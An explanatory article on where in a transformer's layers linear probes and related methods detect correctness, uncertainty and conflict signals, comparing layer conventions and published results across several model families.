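# Where in a transformer's depth uncertainty and conflict are represented

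## What does it mean to say that a signal sits at a certain depth?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It turns each token of the text into a vector of a few thousand numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of steps called layers or blocks. The model turns a vector into probabilities for the next token only after the last block, but anyone who has the model's weights can stop the computation after any block and examine the vectors.

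Researchers do this to find out, among other things, whether the vectors carry a signal that the model is about to give a wrong answer or that two incompatible answers are competing. They often report that this signal is strongest "at layer 17", "in the middle layers", or "near the output". Such a location is harder to interpret than it sounds, because the layer number depends on how one counts, "uncertainty" covers at least four different quantities, and a signal found at one layer may have come from a much earlier one and may have no effect on anything later. Most of the measurements come from models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and public weights, because the method needs access to a model's internals.

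### Blocks and the residual stream

A block does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it. Write h^(ℓ) for the vector at one token position after block ℓ, and h^(0) for the starting vector, which is the token's embedding. Then

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(h^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h^{(\ell-1)})\big)$$

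The attention part (Attn) brings in information from the current and earlier token positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. For simplicity, the formula leaves out a rescaling step before each part, as does the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Applying the formula repeatedly shows that h^(ℓ) is the embedding plus everything that blocks 1 to ℓ have added.

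This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and information that one block adds stays there unless a later block actively removes it. The paper reports hints that some components do remove information, by reading a piece of the stream and adding its negative. Much of the difficulty in locating a signal arises because information persists by default.

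A signal's location depends on token position as well as depth, because each position has its own stack of hidden states. Two studies that report the same layer may therefore have read different hidden states. Studies commonly use the final-token position, the last token of the prompt, whose hidden state the model uses to predict the first token of its answer. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), for example, used Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 blocks and vectors of 2,560 numbers, and kept the embedding and the output of each block at that position, for a total of 35 vectors per prompt. Other studies read the tokens of the answer itself. The choice of position can affect the results. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), error detection in the model Mistral-7B-Instruct spikes at the exact tokens that state the answer.

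### Counting layers

Models differ in how many blocks they have, so a raw layer number means little by itself. Researchers usually use normalised depth instead, which is the layer index divided by the number of layers and runs from 0 at the embedding to 1 at the final layer. For example, later sections discuss layer 17 of 32, layer 24 of 40 and layer 12 of 26. These layer numbers differ by up to a factor of two, but their normalised depths are 0.53, 0.60 and 0.46, all fairly close to the middle.

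Those fractions assume that the count starts at 1 and that the number refers to the state after the block, but some studies use other conventions. If the first block is number 0, "layer 17" is the eighteenth block. If the stored vector is the block's input, it sits one block earlier than the output.

| Label in the study | After the block, counting from 1 | After the block, counting from 0 | Before the block, counting from 1 |
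|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 17 of 32 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Layer 24 of 40 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Layer 12 of 26 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

(Before the block, counting from 0, gives the first column again.)

Papers use all of these conventions, and readers often have to guess which one applies. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) gives results for "all 33 layers" of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 blocks, so it apparently counts the embedding as a layer. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), the list of layers for a Llama model of the same size ends at 31, which suggests counting from 0. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) specifies that its layers 8, 16, 24 and 36 are block outputs, while its layer 47 is the state after a final normalisation. The model in that study also runs its whole stack four times per token, so each token passes through "layer 24" four times.

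An error of one layer is 2.5 to 4 per cent of the depth in the three examples, which is too small to confuse the middle of the stack with the end. It matters when choosing between neighbouring layers or reproducing an intervention at a particular layer, although neighbours tend to resemble each other. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* uses only every second layer because of this resemblance.

Even when layers are counted carefully, normalised depth assumes that the halfway point of one model does roughly the same job as the halfway point of another, and nothing in the architecture guarantees this. Barez and colleagues report decent evidence that separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms, but weaker, rather fragile evidence that their internal representations match. A gap of 0.1 in normalised depth between two model families is therefore weak evidence that the families differ.

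### Probes, AUROC, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders

The standard way to look for a signal is a linear probe. A researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the hidden state at one layer and position, and labels each prompt, for example by whether the model went on to answer it correctly. The researcher then fits a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, while the model itself stays unchanged:

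$$p = \sigma\big(w \cdot h^{(\ell)} + b\big)$$

Here w is a direction in the space of hidden states, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A test on held-out prompts gives a score for that layer, and repeating the process at every layer shows how the score changes with depth.

The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which found that classes became steadily easier to separate in layers closer to the output. The paper attributes this pattern to training, which forces the last layer to separate the classes. A language model is trained to predict tokens, which does not directly force its last layer to separate right answers from wrong ones. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a probe for errors to keep getting more accurate all the way to the last layer.

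Papers usually report a probe's performance as AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for errors scores three wrong answers and two right ones. If the wrong answer gets the higher error score in five of the six possible pairs, the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is not directly comparable with accuracy. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, a probe that always outputs "right" has an accuracy of 0.8 but an AUROC of 0.5.

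A probe can also score well by detecting something other than the property it was trained to find. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be detecting which word is present. Similarly, a probe for errors might detect the topic of the question if the model is bad at some topics. As a partial check, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels and seeing how much of its accuracy remains.

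The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix directly to an intermediate hidden state, skipping the remaining blocks. It requires no additional training and gives a next-token prediction at every layer, which shows how the prediction changes with depth.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) goes about it differently and needs no labels. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite hidden states as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the form that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out, an encoder turns the hidden state h into a long list of activations z, and a decoder rebuilds h from the list:

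$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(h - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert \hat h - h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

so the rebuilt vector has to be close to the original while most of z stays at zero. A larger λ makes z sparser. A popular variant drops the penalty and simply keeps the K largest activations. Each column of W_dec is a feature, and its entry in z shows how strongly the feature is present. The ordinary kind of SAE learns from one layer only. Feature 500 of the layer-12 dictionary therefore has no built-in connection with feature 500 of the layer-20 dictionary.

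### What "uncertainty" and "conflict" refer to

Suppose a model is asked: "A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost?" It answers "10 cents" in half of its samples and "$0.10" in the other half. How uncertain the model is depends on whether we count these as two answers or as two ways of writing the same answer.

The model is quite uncertain when measured by output entropy, the spread of its probabilities over possible answers. Two equally likely strings give 1 bit under the formula H = −Σ p log₂ p. But both strings mean the same thing, so the entropy is 0 if we first group answers by meaning, for instance by putting two answers together whenever each implies the other. Its likely error is high, since the right answer is five cents. Its wording shows no uncertainty at all, because it never writes "I think" or "I'm not sure".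 A probe trained on one of these quantities need not agree with a probe trained on another, so two such probes can have different best layers without contradicting each other.

The main distinction here is between the spread of a model's predictions and the likelihood that its answer is wrong. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) defines uncertainty as the dispersion of the model's predictive state, which, unlike the correctness of an answer, has no true value to check it against. Many studies that claim to find uncertainty in hidden states train on correctness labels. What they find is better called a correctness signal, meaning information that predicts whether the answer will be right. For example, *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) took hidden states after the question and before the first token of the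 answer, in three model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and trained linear probes to predict whether the answer would be correct. The probes did better than the models' stated confidence, so in practice the confidence a model states does not always reflect how likely it is to be right.

"Conflict" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a context-memory conflict or competition between features. In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The researcher creates the conflict and knows which prompts contain one. Competition between features, however, has to be inferred from the activations of a sparse autoencoder. The proposed sign is feature rivalry, a negative correlation between two features across prompts, which can occur without a contradiction in any prompt. Features can also be negatively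 correlated without competing. For example, a feature for French text and a feature for computer code will rarely be active together simply because few prompts contain both.

Conflict and uncertainty also do not have to occur together. A model may follow the passage and answer "Rome" with an output entropy near zero.

### Readable, written, used

Saying that a signal is localised at layer 17 could mean that a probe can read the signal there, that block 17 first writes it into the residual stream, or that changing it at layer 17 changes the model's output.

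A signal can become readable at one depth and be used at another, as in this toy model with ten blocks. Let s be +1 if the model lacks the fact needed to answer a question and −1 if it has it. Block 3 computes s from the rest of the hidden state, where a linear probe cannot read it, and adds it to a coordinate called a. Block 6 reads a and adds its value to another coordinate, o, which pushes the output towards "I don't know". No other block reads or changes either coordinate.

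| State after block | a | o | AUROC of a linear probe | Does setting a to zero here change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| 3 to 5 | s | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 6 to 10 | s | s | 1 | No |

Block 3 writes the signal to a, and the residual stream carries it forward, so a probe can read it from layer 3 to layer 10. Setting a to zero matters only at layers 3 to 5, because from block 6 onwards the model has already passed the information on and no longer uses a. A researcher who saw only the probe curve would find a perfect score at layer 9 and might wrongly conclude that layer 9 contributes to this model's caution.

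If blocks 7 to 10 now add unrelated material to both coordinates, the probe's score drops towards the end and its best layers lie in the middle of the stack, even though the signal's origin hasn't changed. A probe curve peaks at the layer where the signal is easiest to separate from everything else in the hidden state, which can be well after the block that wrote it.

The claim that a signal s is "first written" at a given layer and position is best taken to mean that a simple probe can first read it there. The prompt fixes every hidden state, so a decoder with unlimited power could work out s from the embeddings of all the tokens by redoing the model's own computation. Barez and colleagues raise a version of this worry about complex probes, which may compute a property themselves instead of finding it. A block puts s into a usable form. Even when a simple probe first reads s at one position,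 attention may have copied it from another position where it was readable earlier.

To show that a signal is used, one has to interfere. Researchers can project the probe's direction w out of the hidden state,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

and see whether the output changes. They can add a direction (steering), set a feature's activation to zero (suppression), or copy a hidden state from one run into another (activation patching). In the toy model, patching the entire hidden state at layer 8 would change the output even though zeroing a would not, because o comes along with the rest. So a causal result belongs to a layer, a position and a direction together.

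Interventions can also be inconclusive. Barez and colleagues point out that an unchanged output after a removal does not prove that the model didn't use the information, because it may have read a second copy. Successful steering does not establish the mechanism either, because the added vector may work through an unintended route.

A signal can be perfectly readable in a model's output scores and still have no effect on its answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which the correct label Z is either 0 or 1, and the model's scores for options 0 and 1 are 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model picks option 0 every time, even though Z can be read exactly from that score.

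*What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues still count comparing layers as a proper use of probes. That seems right, provided one concludes only that the information is more readable at one layer than at another.

### Four observation points

Liang and colleagues ask a related question about place, along a different axis. They distinguish four kinds of object from which one could estimate uncertainty, and call them lenses:

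- the structural lens takes the separate updates that attention heads and MLPs add to the residual stream
- the representational lens takes the hidden state, which is the sum of those updates
- the distributional lens takes the probabilities over tokens that the output matrix produces from the hidden state
- the semantical lens takes the probabilities over meanings, after grouping answers that say the same thing

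Each object is a function of the one before it, so information lost at one step cannot be recovered later. Summing the components' outputs loses which component contributed what, converting the vector to token probabilities loses its length, and grouping by meaning loses the wording. Whether these losses matter depends on what is being predicted. If that depends only on meaning, the last object is sufficient.

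"Further in" here means fewer processing steps applied to the hidden state, whichever layer it came from. For example, the logit lens can convert a hidden state from either layer 5 or layer 30 into token probabilities.

To test the ordering, Liang and colleagues predicted whether answers were correct, using three models on two sets of open trivia questions (TriviaQA and PopQA) and one multiple-choice exam (MMLU). The AUROC values were:

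| Questions and model | Structural | Representational | Distributional | Semantical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.910 | 0.908 | 0.884 | 0.871 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.893 | 0.884 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.882 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.929 | 0.922 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.921 | 0.912 | 0.906 | 0.909 |
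| PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.913 | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.893 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.803 | 0.796 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 | 0.796 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.775 | 0.774 | 0.773 | 0.768 |

The values mostly fall slightly from left to right, as the theory predicts. Hidden states score between 0.001 and 0.043 higher than meanings. A few cases reverse the order, such as the base Qwen model on PopQA, where meanings do slightly better than token probabilities. Each column contains all the features of the columns to its right and adds new ones, so a perfect decoder would never do worse with the larger set. The reversals must therefore come from the fitted probes, which can do worse when given more features. They give a rough idea of how seriously to take a difference of a few thousandths.

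Because the feature sets are nested, the representational column gives the score for hidden states combined with the semantical features, which come from the model's most likely answer plus 20 sampled ones. It does not measure how well a hidden state performs alone, so it is not a suitable benchmark for the single-layer probes in other studies.

The hidden state adds most in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) may change how correctness information is spread across the hidden state. Their table gives this little support, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is also instruction-tuned and its gain from token probabilities to hidden states is only 0.005 on TriviaQA and 0.008 on PopQA, about the same as for the base Qwen model.

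The breakdown by confidence, reported for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is more useful. Hidden states help most with confident errors, where the model gives a high probability to a wrong answer and the output shows little sign of the mistake. The extra signal does not seem to come from the part of the vector that the output matrix barely uses. A probe on that part alone predicts correctness well, but adding it to the part that the output matrix expresses strongly improves the prediction very little. Grouping by meaning needs repeated sampling for every question, while a probe on hidden states needs a set of labelled answers for training and then a single pass through the model.

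## At which layers can a probe tell that an answer will be wrong?

Probes usually detect wrong answers best somewhere past the middle of a model's layers, but studies differ on how far past. Most of the best layers they report lie between a little under half the depth and almost the end, and they can vary widely even for a single model.

Researchers predicted errors from a model's internals before they compared layers systematically. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. Later work fits such a classifier at every layer and compares the scores.

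### One probe per layer and dataset

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, scanned nine models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used 16 datasets, which cover fact lookup, common sense, school science, questions with lists as answers, maths word problems and programming. For each model and dataset they went through the same steps:

1. The model answers every question, with its weights frozen.
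2. A question gets the label 1 if the model's answer equals the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.
3. At each layer, a logistic regression learns to predict this label from the hidden state the model has when it is about to answer.
4. Each probe then predicts the labels of held-out questions from the same dataset.

A model with 32 layers therefore needs 512 probes. Cohen and colleagues also trained one probe per layer on all the datasets together. They call the resulting directions uncertainty vectors, but list as a limitation that the labels record correctness, not uncertainty.

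In Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has 32 layers, probes at layer 17 have the highest average accuracy across the datasets, and accuracy declines gradually at earlier and later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 32 layers, the best layer is 18. Across the models, the most reliable layers lie between half and three quarters of the depth, or layers 16 to 24 in a 32-layer model.

The signal is modest even at the best layer. For Mistral, the probe's accuracy ranges from 0.550 on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) to 0.782 on a set of questions about named entities. Cohen and colleagues compare these values with a random baseline of 0.5, which is the right comparison only if the model gets half of the questions wrong. For Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, the best layer's accuracy is 0.444. It would be odd for the best of 16 layers to score below 0.5 on a large test set, so some of the test sets were probably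 small. Cohen and colleagues give no error bars and argue that with nine models and 16 datasets the statistical errors are very likely negligible. That may be true for the broad shape of the curve, but it doesn't establish that layer 17 is better than layer 16 or 19.

They also report precision, the share of answers flagged as wrong that really are wrong. Precision drops markedly in the last layers, which means that a larger share of the flagged answers are correct. Cohen and colleagues instead interpret the drop as late probes flagging more of the incorrect answers. Either way, the last layers are a poor place for this kind of probe.

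Instruction tuning makes probes more accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and their accuracy peaks several layers earlier than in the base versions. The same happens in a Mistral model that was trained to use a special "I don't know" token added to its vocabulary. Model size makes little difference to accuracy. Probes score about the same on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and their peak accuracy is about 1.1 points lower on the 1-billion model.

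### Different datasets, different directions

Cohen and colleagues compared the directions that their probes learned for different datasets at the same layer. At layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all pairs of directions are close to orthogonal. A probe trained on one dataset often falls to chance on another, although probes do transfer between sets of maths problems and between fact-lookup datasets. From this, the researchers conclude that a model has several types of uncertainty.

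Two probes can have orthogonal directions and still read the same signal. In the ten-block toy model of the previous section, the coordinates a and o both hold the signal s from block 6 onwards. A probe that reads only a is orthogonal to one that reads only o, yet both are perfect. Similarly, Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found three directions for refusal in Qwen3-1.7B that lie 50 to 81 degrees apart. Pushing the hidden state along any of them turns most of the model's wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal.

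The failures of transfer are better evidence, and the results are mixed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a direction on trivia questions and found that it also predicts success on quite different knowledge datasets. In Kazei's experiments, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81 per cent of its advantage when moved between three factual datasets, but the advantage collapsed in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained a linear probe on two of three datasets (trivia, GSM8K and medical exam questions) and tested it on the third. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.57, so almost nothing transferred. Probes seem to transfer between similar tasks in some models, but rarely between very different tasks.

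Layer choice may also help explain why Cohen and colleagues report better transfer for the instruction-tuned Llama than for the base models. The transfer results they show for the base models come from layer 26 of Llama and layer 27 of Mistral, both later than their own best band of layers. For the instruction-tuned Llama, they show layer 15. The comparison therefore changes both the training and the layer.

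### Separate readings of attention and MLP updates

Bu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *DUD*, place the best signal later. Their method doesn't read the hidden state. It measures how the probability of the model's answer reacts when they repair one component of a damaged run:

1. They run the model normally and store the update that each attention part and each MLP adds to the residual stream.
2. They add random noise to the embeddings and run the model again, which makes the answer less likely.
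3. They repeat the noisy run, but replace the update of one component at one layer with the stored one.

The restoration score compares the three probabilities of an answer token:

$$S = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}$$

Bu and colleagues average the change over all the tokens of the answer. If the probability is 0.8 in the clean run, 0.3 in the noisy run and 0.2 after the repair, S is −0.2. Most scores are negative, presumably because a clean update doesn't fit the noisy state around it. Bu and colleagues interpret a large negative score as a sign that the answer is fragile.

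An answer counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference, is at least 0.5. With these labels, one can compute an AUROC for each component's restoration score. The table gives the best layer for each type of component, with the AUROC in brackets. Unlike TriviaQA and HotpotQA, SQuAD and HaluEval supply a passage that contains the answer.

| Model and component | SQuAD | TriviaQA | HaluEval | HotpotQA |
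|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers), attention | 26 (0.688) | 22 (0.735) | 26 (0.715) | 26 (0.741) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MLP | 15 (0.661) | 15 (0.679) | 15 (0.679) | 15 (0.698) |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), attention | 15 (0.812) | 24 (0.649) | 24 (0.833) | 24 (0.702) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP | 24 (0.817) | 24 (0.674) | 24 (0.864) | 23 (0.717) |
| Gemma-2-9B (42 layers), attention | 38 (0.711) | 39 (0.604) | 28 (0.654) | 28 (0.651) |
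| Gemma-2-9B, MLP | 20 (0.702) | 21 (0.602) | 38 (0.648) | 21 (0.613) |

For each model and dataset, Bu and colleagues pick the better of the two components, attention or MLP. The best layers are 22 to 26 in Qwen, 23 and 24 in Llama, and 28 to 39 in Gemma, and the paper calls this late location universal. The full table supports a weaker claim. MLP scores always peak at layer 15 in Qwen, just past the middle, and usually at layer 20 or 21 in Gemma. Llama's layer 24 is at three quarters of the depth, which is inside the band of Cohen and colleagues. Some late layers also win by very little. On TriviaQA, Gemma's best attention layer beats its best MLP layer by 0.002, which moves the best layer from 21 to 39.

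Bu and colleagues' detector, a small neural network, combines the scores from every layer and reaches an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.95 on Llama. They also retrained it without some of the layers. The most harmful removal was layers 1 to 10 on HaluEval and TriviaQA, layers 11 to 21 on HotpotQA, and layers 22 to 32 on SQuAD. They conclude that there is no single "golden layer", which fits their data better than the claim about late layers.

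### Concentration of attention

For each token that a model processes, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, used the concentration of these weights to predict errors. His measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the head's weights P and equal weights on all T tokens:

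$$D = \log T - H(P)$$

Here H is the entropy of the attention weights. With eight tokens, D is 0 if the head spreads its weight evenly and log 8, or about 2.08, if it puts all its weight on one token. Van Dijk averaged D over the tokens of the answer to get one number per head, then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero. The heads with nonzero coefficients indicate where the probe's information comes from.

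The AUROC on TriviaQA is 0.835 to 0.846 in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Van Dijk concludes that the signal is concentrated in the middle layers, on the basis of how the selected heads divide over the thirds of the stack:

| Share of selected heads | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early third | 33.8% | 15.5% | 28.1% |
| Middle third | 46.3% | 53.5% | 35.9% |
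| Late third | 20.0% | 31.0% | 35.9% |

The middle third leads clearly in Llama and Mistral and ties with the late third in Qwen. A second test supports this less strongly. For Llama on TriviaQA, the AUROC is 0.858 with all heads, 0.844 without the middle layers, 0.849 without the early ones, and 0.862 without the late ones. Removing the 50 heads with the largest weights, which ought to matter, raises it to 0.872. The drop from removing the middle layers is about as large as this rise. Many heads therefore carry overlapping information, and with this much overlap, the penalty's selection among them is also somewhat arbitrary.

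### The best layers side by side

Several other studies scanned the layers of similar models. Mrykhin and Malykh fitted linear probes to three Qwen3 models, before the answer and near its end. Kazei probed the last token of the prompt and compared several labels. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) covers errors in step-by-step reasoning, and *DRIFT* (2026) short answers to web questions. The layer numbers below are as published.

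| Study | Model | Layers | Label | Tokens read | Best layer | Normalised depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 32 | Correct answer | Last of prompt | 17 | 0.53 | Accuracy only |
| Cohen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Correct answer | Last of prompt | 18 | 0.56 | Accuracy only |
| Bu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Word overlap | Answer | 22–26 | 0.79–0.93 | 0.69–0.74 |
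| Bu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Word overlap | Answer | 23–24 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.67–0.86 |
| Bu and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 42 | Word overlap | Answer | 28–39 | 0.67–0.93 | 0.60–0.71 |
| van Dijk | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B | 28, 36, 32 | Correct answer | Answer | Mostly middle third | 0.33–0.67 | 0.767–0.945 (all heads) |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | Wrong answer | Before / after answer | 19 / 19 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.51–0.82 (after) |
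| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-8B | 36 | Wrong answer | Before / after answer | 25 / 25 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.70–0.78 (after) |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-32B | 64 | Wrong answer | Before / after answer | 53 / 57 | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.70–0.76 (after) |
| Kazei | Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | Correct answer | Last of prompt | Near the middle | About 0.5 | Accuracy only |
| Kazei | Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | Refusal or wrong answer | Last of prompt | 28 | 1.00 | 0.944 |
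| *Streaming Hallucination Detection* | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Error in reasoning | Reasoning | 16 | 0.50 | 0.880 |
| *Streaming Hallucination Detection* | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Error in reasoning | Reasoning | 20 | 0.71 | 0.867 |
| *DRIFT* | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Wrong answer | Answer | 20 | 0.71 | 0.877 |

The AUROC values in the table are weak evidence about which layer or method is better, because the studies used different questions and had different error rates.

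The differences in depth remain even when the model family and size stay the same. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer is 16, 18 or 24 depending on the study, and *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) puts it near block 14 for a version with compressed weights. These layers span about 0.3 in normalised depth. Results for Qwen2.5-7B are at normalised depths of 0.54 (the MLP scores of Bu and colleagues), 0.71, 0.79 and 0.93, and *Detection Without Correction* (2026) adds one at 0.85.

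### Why the best layers differ

Kazei's experiment shows most clearly that the best layer depends on the label, because the model, the token and the type of probe stay the same. The questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the model's training data ends. A probe for whether the answer will be correct does best near the middle layers, while a probe that separates refusals from wrong answers improves all the way to the last block. This makes sense if refusals differ from wrong answers largely in their first words, since the model finalizes its next-token prediction in the last block. Studies that count refusals as errors may therefore find a later peak than studies that leave them out. Smaller differences between labels, such as exact match against word overlap, may also move the peak, but these studies don't test that.

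Token position had little effect on the best layer in the one direct comparison, by Mrykhin and Malykh. The median best layer over three datasets was the same before and after the answer in the two smaller models, and moved from layer 53 to layer 57 in the 32-billion-parameter model. The dataset made a bigger difference. Before the answer, the median relative depth of the best layer over the three models was 0.58 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for GSM8K and 0.83 for the medical questions. These medians are rough, since each rests on three values. The smallest model's AUROC on the medical questions was only 0.514, so the choice of best layer there is essentially noise.

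Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting layers from the end instead of using normalised depth, because their best layers lie 7 to 11 layers before the end in all three models. The idea is reasonable, but three models from one family are too few to establish it.

What the probe reads matters at least as much. With the same answers, labels and noise, Bu and colleagues found that the best layer in Qwen was 15 for MLPs and usually 26 for attention, so the choice of component alone can shift the best layer by 0.39 in normalised depth. A score based on one block's update also need not peak at the same layer as a probe on the hidden state, because the hidden state includes the updates of all earlier blocks.

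The effect of training is harder to judge. *Detection Without Correction* attributes the late peak of Qwen2.5-7B to instruction tuning, whereas Cohen and colleagues found earlier peaks after instruction tuning. Cohen and colleagues have better evidence because they compared tuned and base versions of the same models. *Detection Without Correction* compares seven models that differ in many ways, with best depths including 9 per cent in GPT-2 Small, 59 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 25 per cent in Pythia-6.9B. For Pythia-410M, the best layer is the embedding, which contains only the identity of the token at that position, and the paper warns that this result may be an artefact.

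Finally, many of the curves are so flat that their highest point means little. *HaluNet* (2025) averages the AUROC of a detector over each third of the stack. The table gives the average for the middle third and its lead over the other two:

| Model and dataset | AUROC, middle third | Lead over early third | Lead over late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, SQuAD | 0.855 | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.812 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
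| Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.721 | −0.002 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3-14B, SQuAD | 0.887 | 0.040 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 0.922 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-14B, Natural Questions | 0.799 | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Probes on the middle third of layers score highest in five of the six rows, but never by more than 0.043. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection*, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B falls by only 0.019 between layer 20 and layer 26.

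Sampling noise can reorder layers that are this close. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers and a true AUROC of 0.70, the standard error of the measured AUROC is about 0.012. Two layers tested on the same answers share part of this error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.007, so a gap of 0.002 or 0.005 is too small to rank them. For each peak, Kazei also reports all the layers whose accuracy is within one standard deviation of it. For correctness on obscure questions, this range covers nearly the whole network.

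These studies can separate a few causes of disagreement, each within a single setting: the label in Qwen3-1.7B, the position and dataset within the Qwen3 family, and the component in the three models of Bu and colleagues. They can't show how much each cause contributes to the disagreement between Cohen and colleagues and Bu and colleagues, because those two studies differ in the label, the tokens, the datasets, the type of probe and some of the models. It is fair to say that linear probes on hidden states in models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters predict correctness best somewhere between half and three quarters of the depth. Locating the peak more exactly requires error bars on the difference between layers.

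### The difficulty of the question

A probe for errors may instead be detecting a property of the question. The most obvious one is difficulty, since models get hard questions wrong more often.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests this on Ouro-RLTT, the 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. The probe reads hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on synthetic logic problems, using only attempts that haven't stated an answer by then. In a first experiment, it predicts whether the eventual answer will be right with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens, so the hidden states appear to add a great deal of information beyond those probabilities.

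A second experiment uses 1,164 new questions and a stronger baseline. Besides the token probabilities, the baseline uses six features of each question: the prompt length, the correct option, and the numbers of proof steps, variables, facts and rules.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and facts about the question | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
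| All of these together | 0.734 |

The hidden states now add 0.053, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The test included only 59 wrong answers, too few to confirm or rule out a small gain. The same hidden states add 0.153 over a baseline of token probabilities alone.

Comparing two attempts at the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation. Ouro-RLTT sometimes gets a question right in one sample and wrong in another. In 73 such pairs, the probe gives the correct attempt the better score 74 per cent of the time (interval 64 to 83 per cent), compared with 52 per cent for the baseline. The probe must therefore be using some information about the particular attempt.

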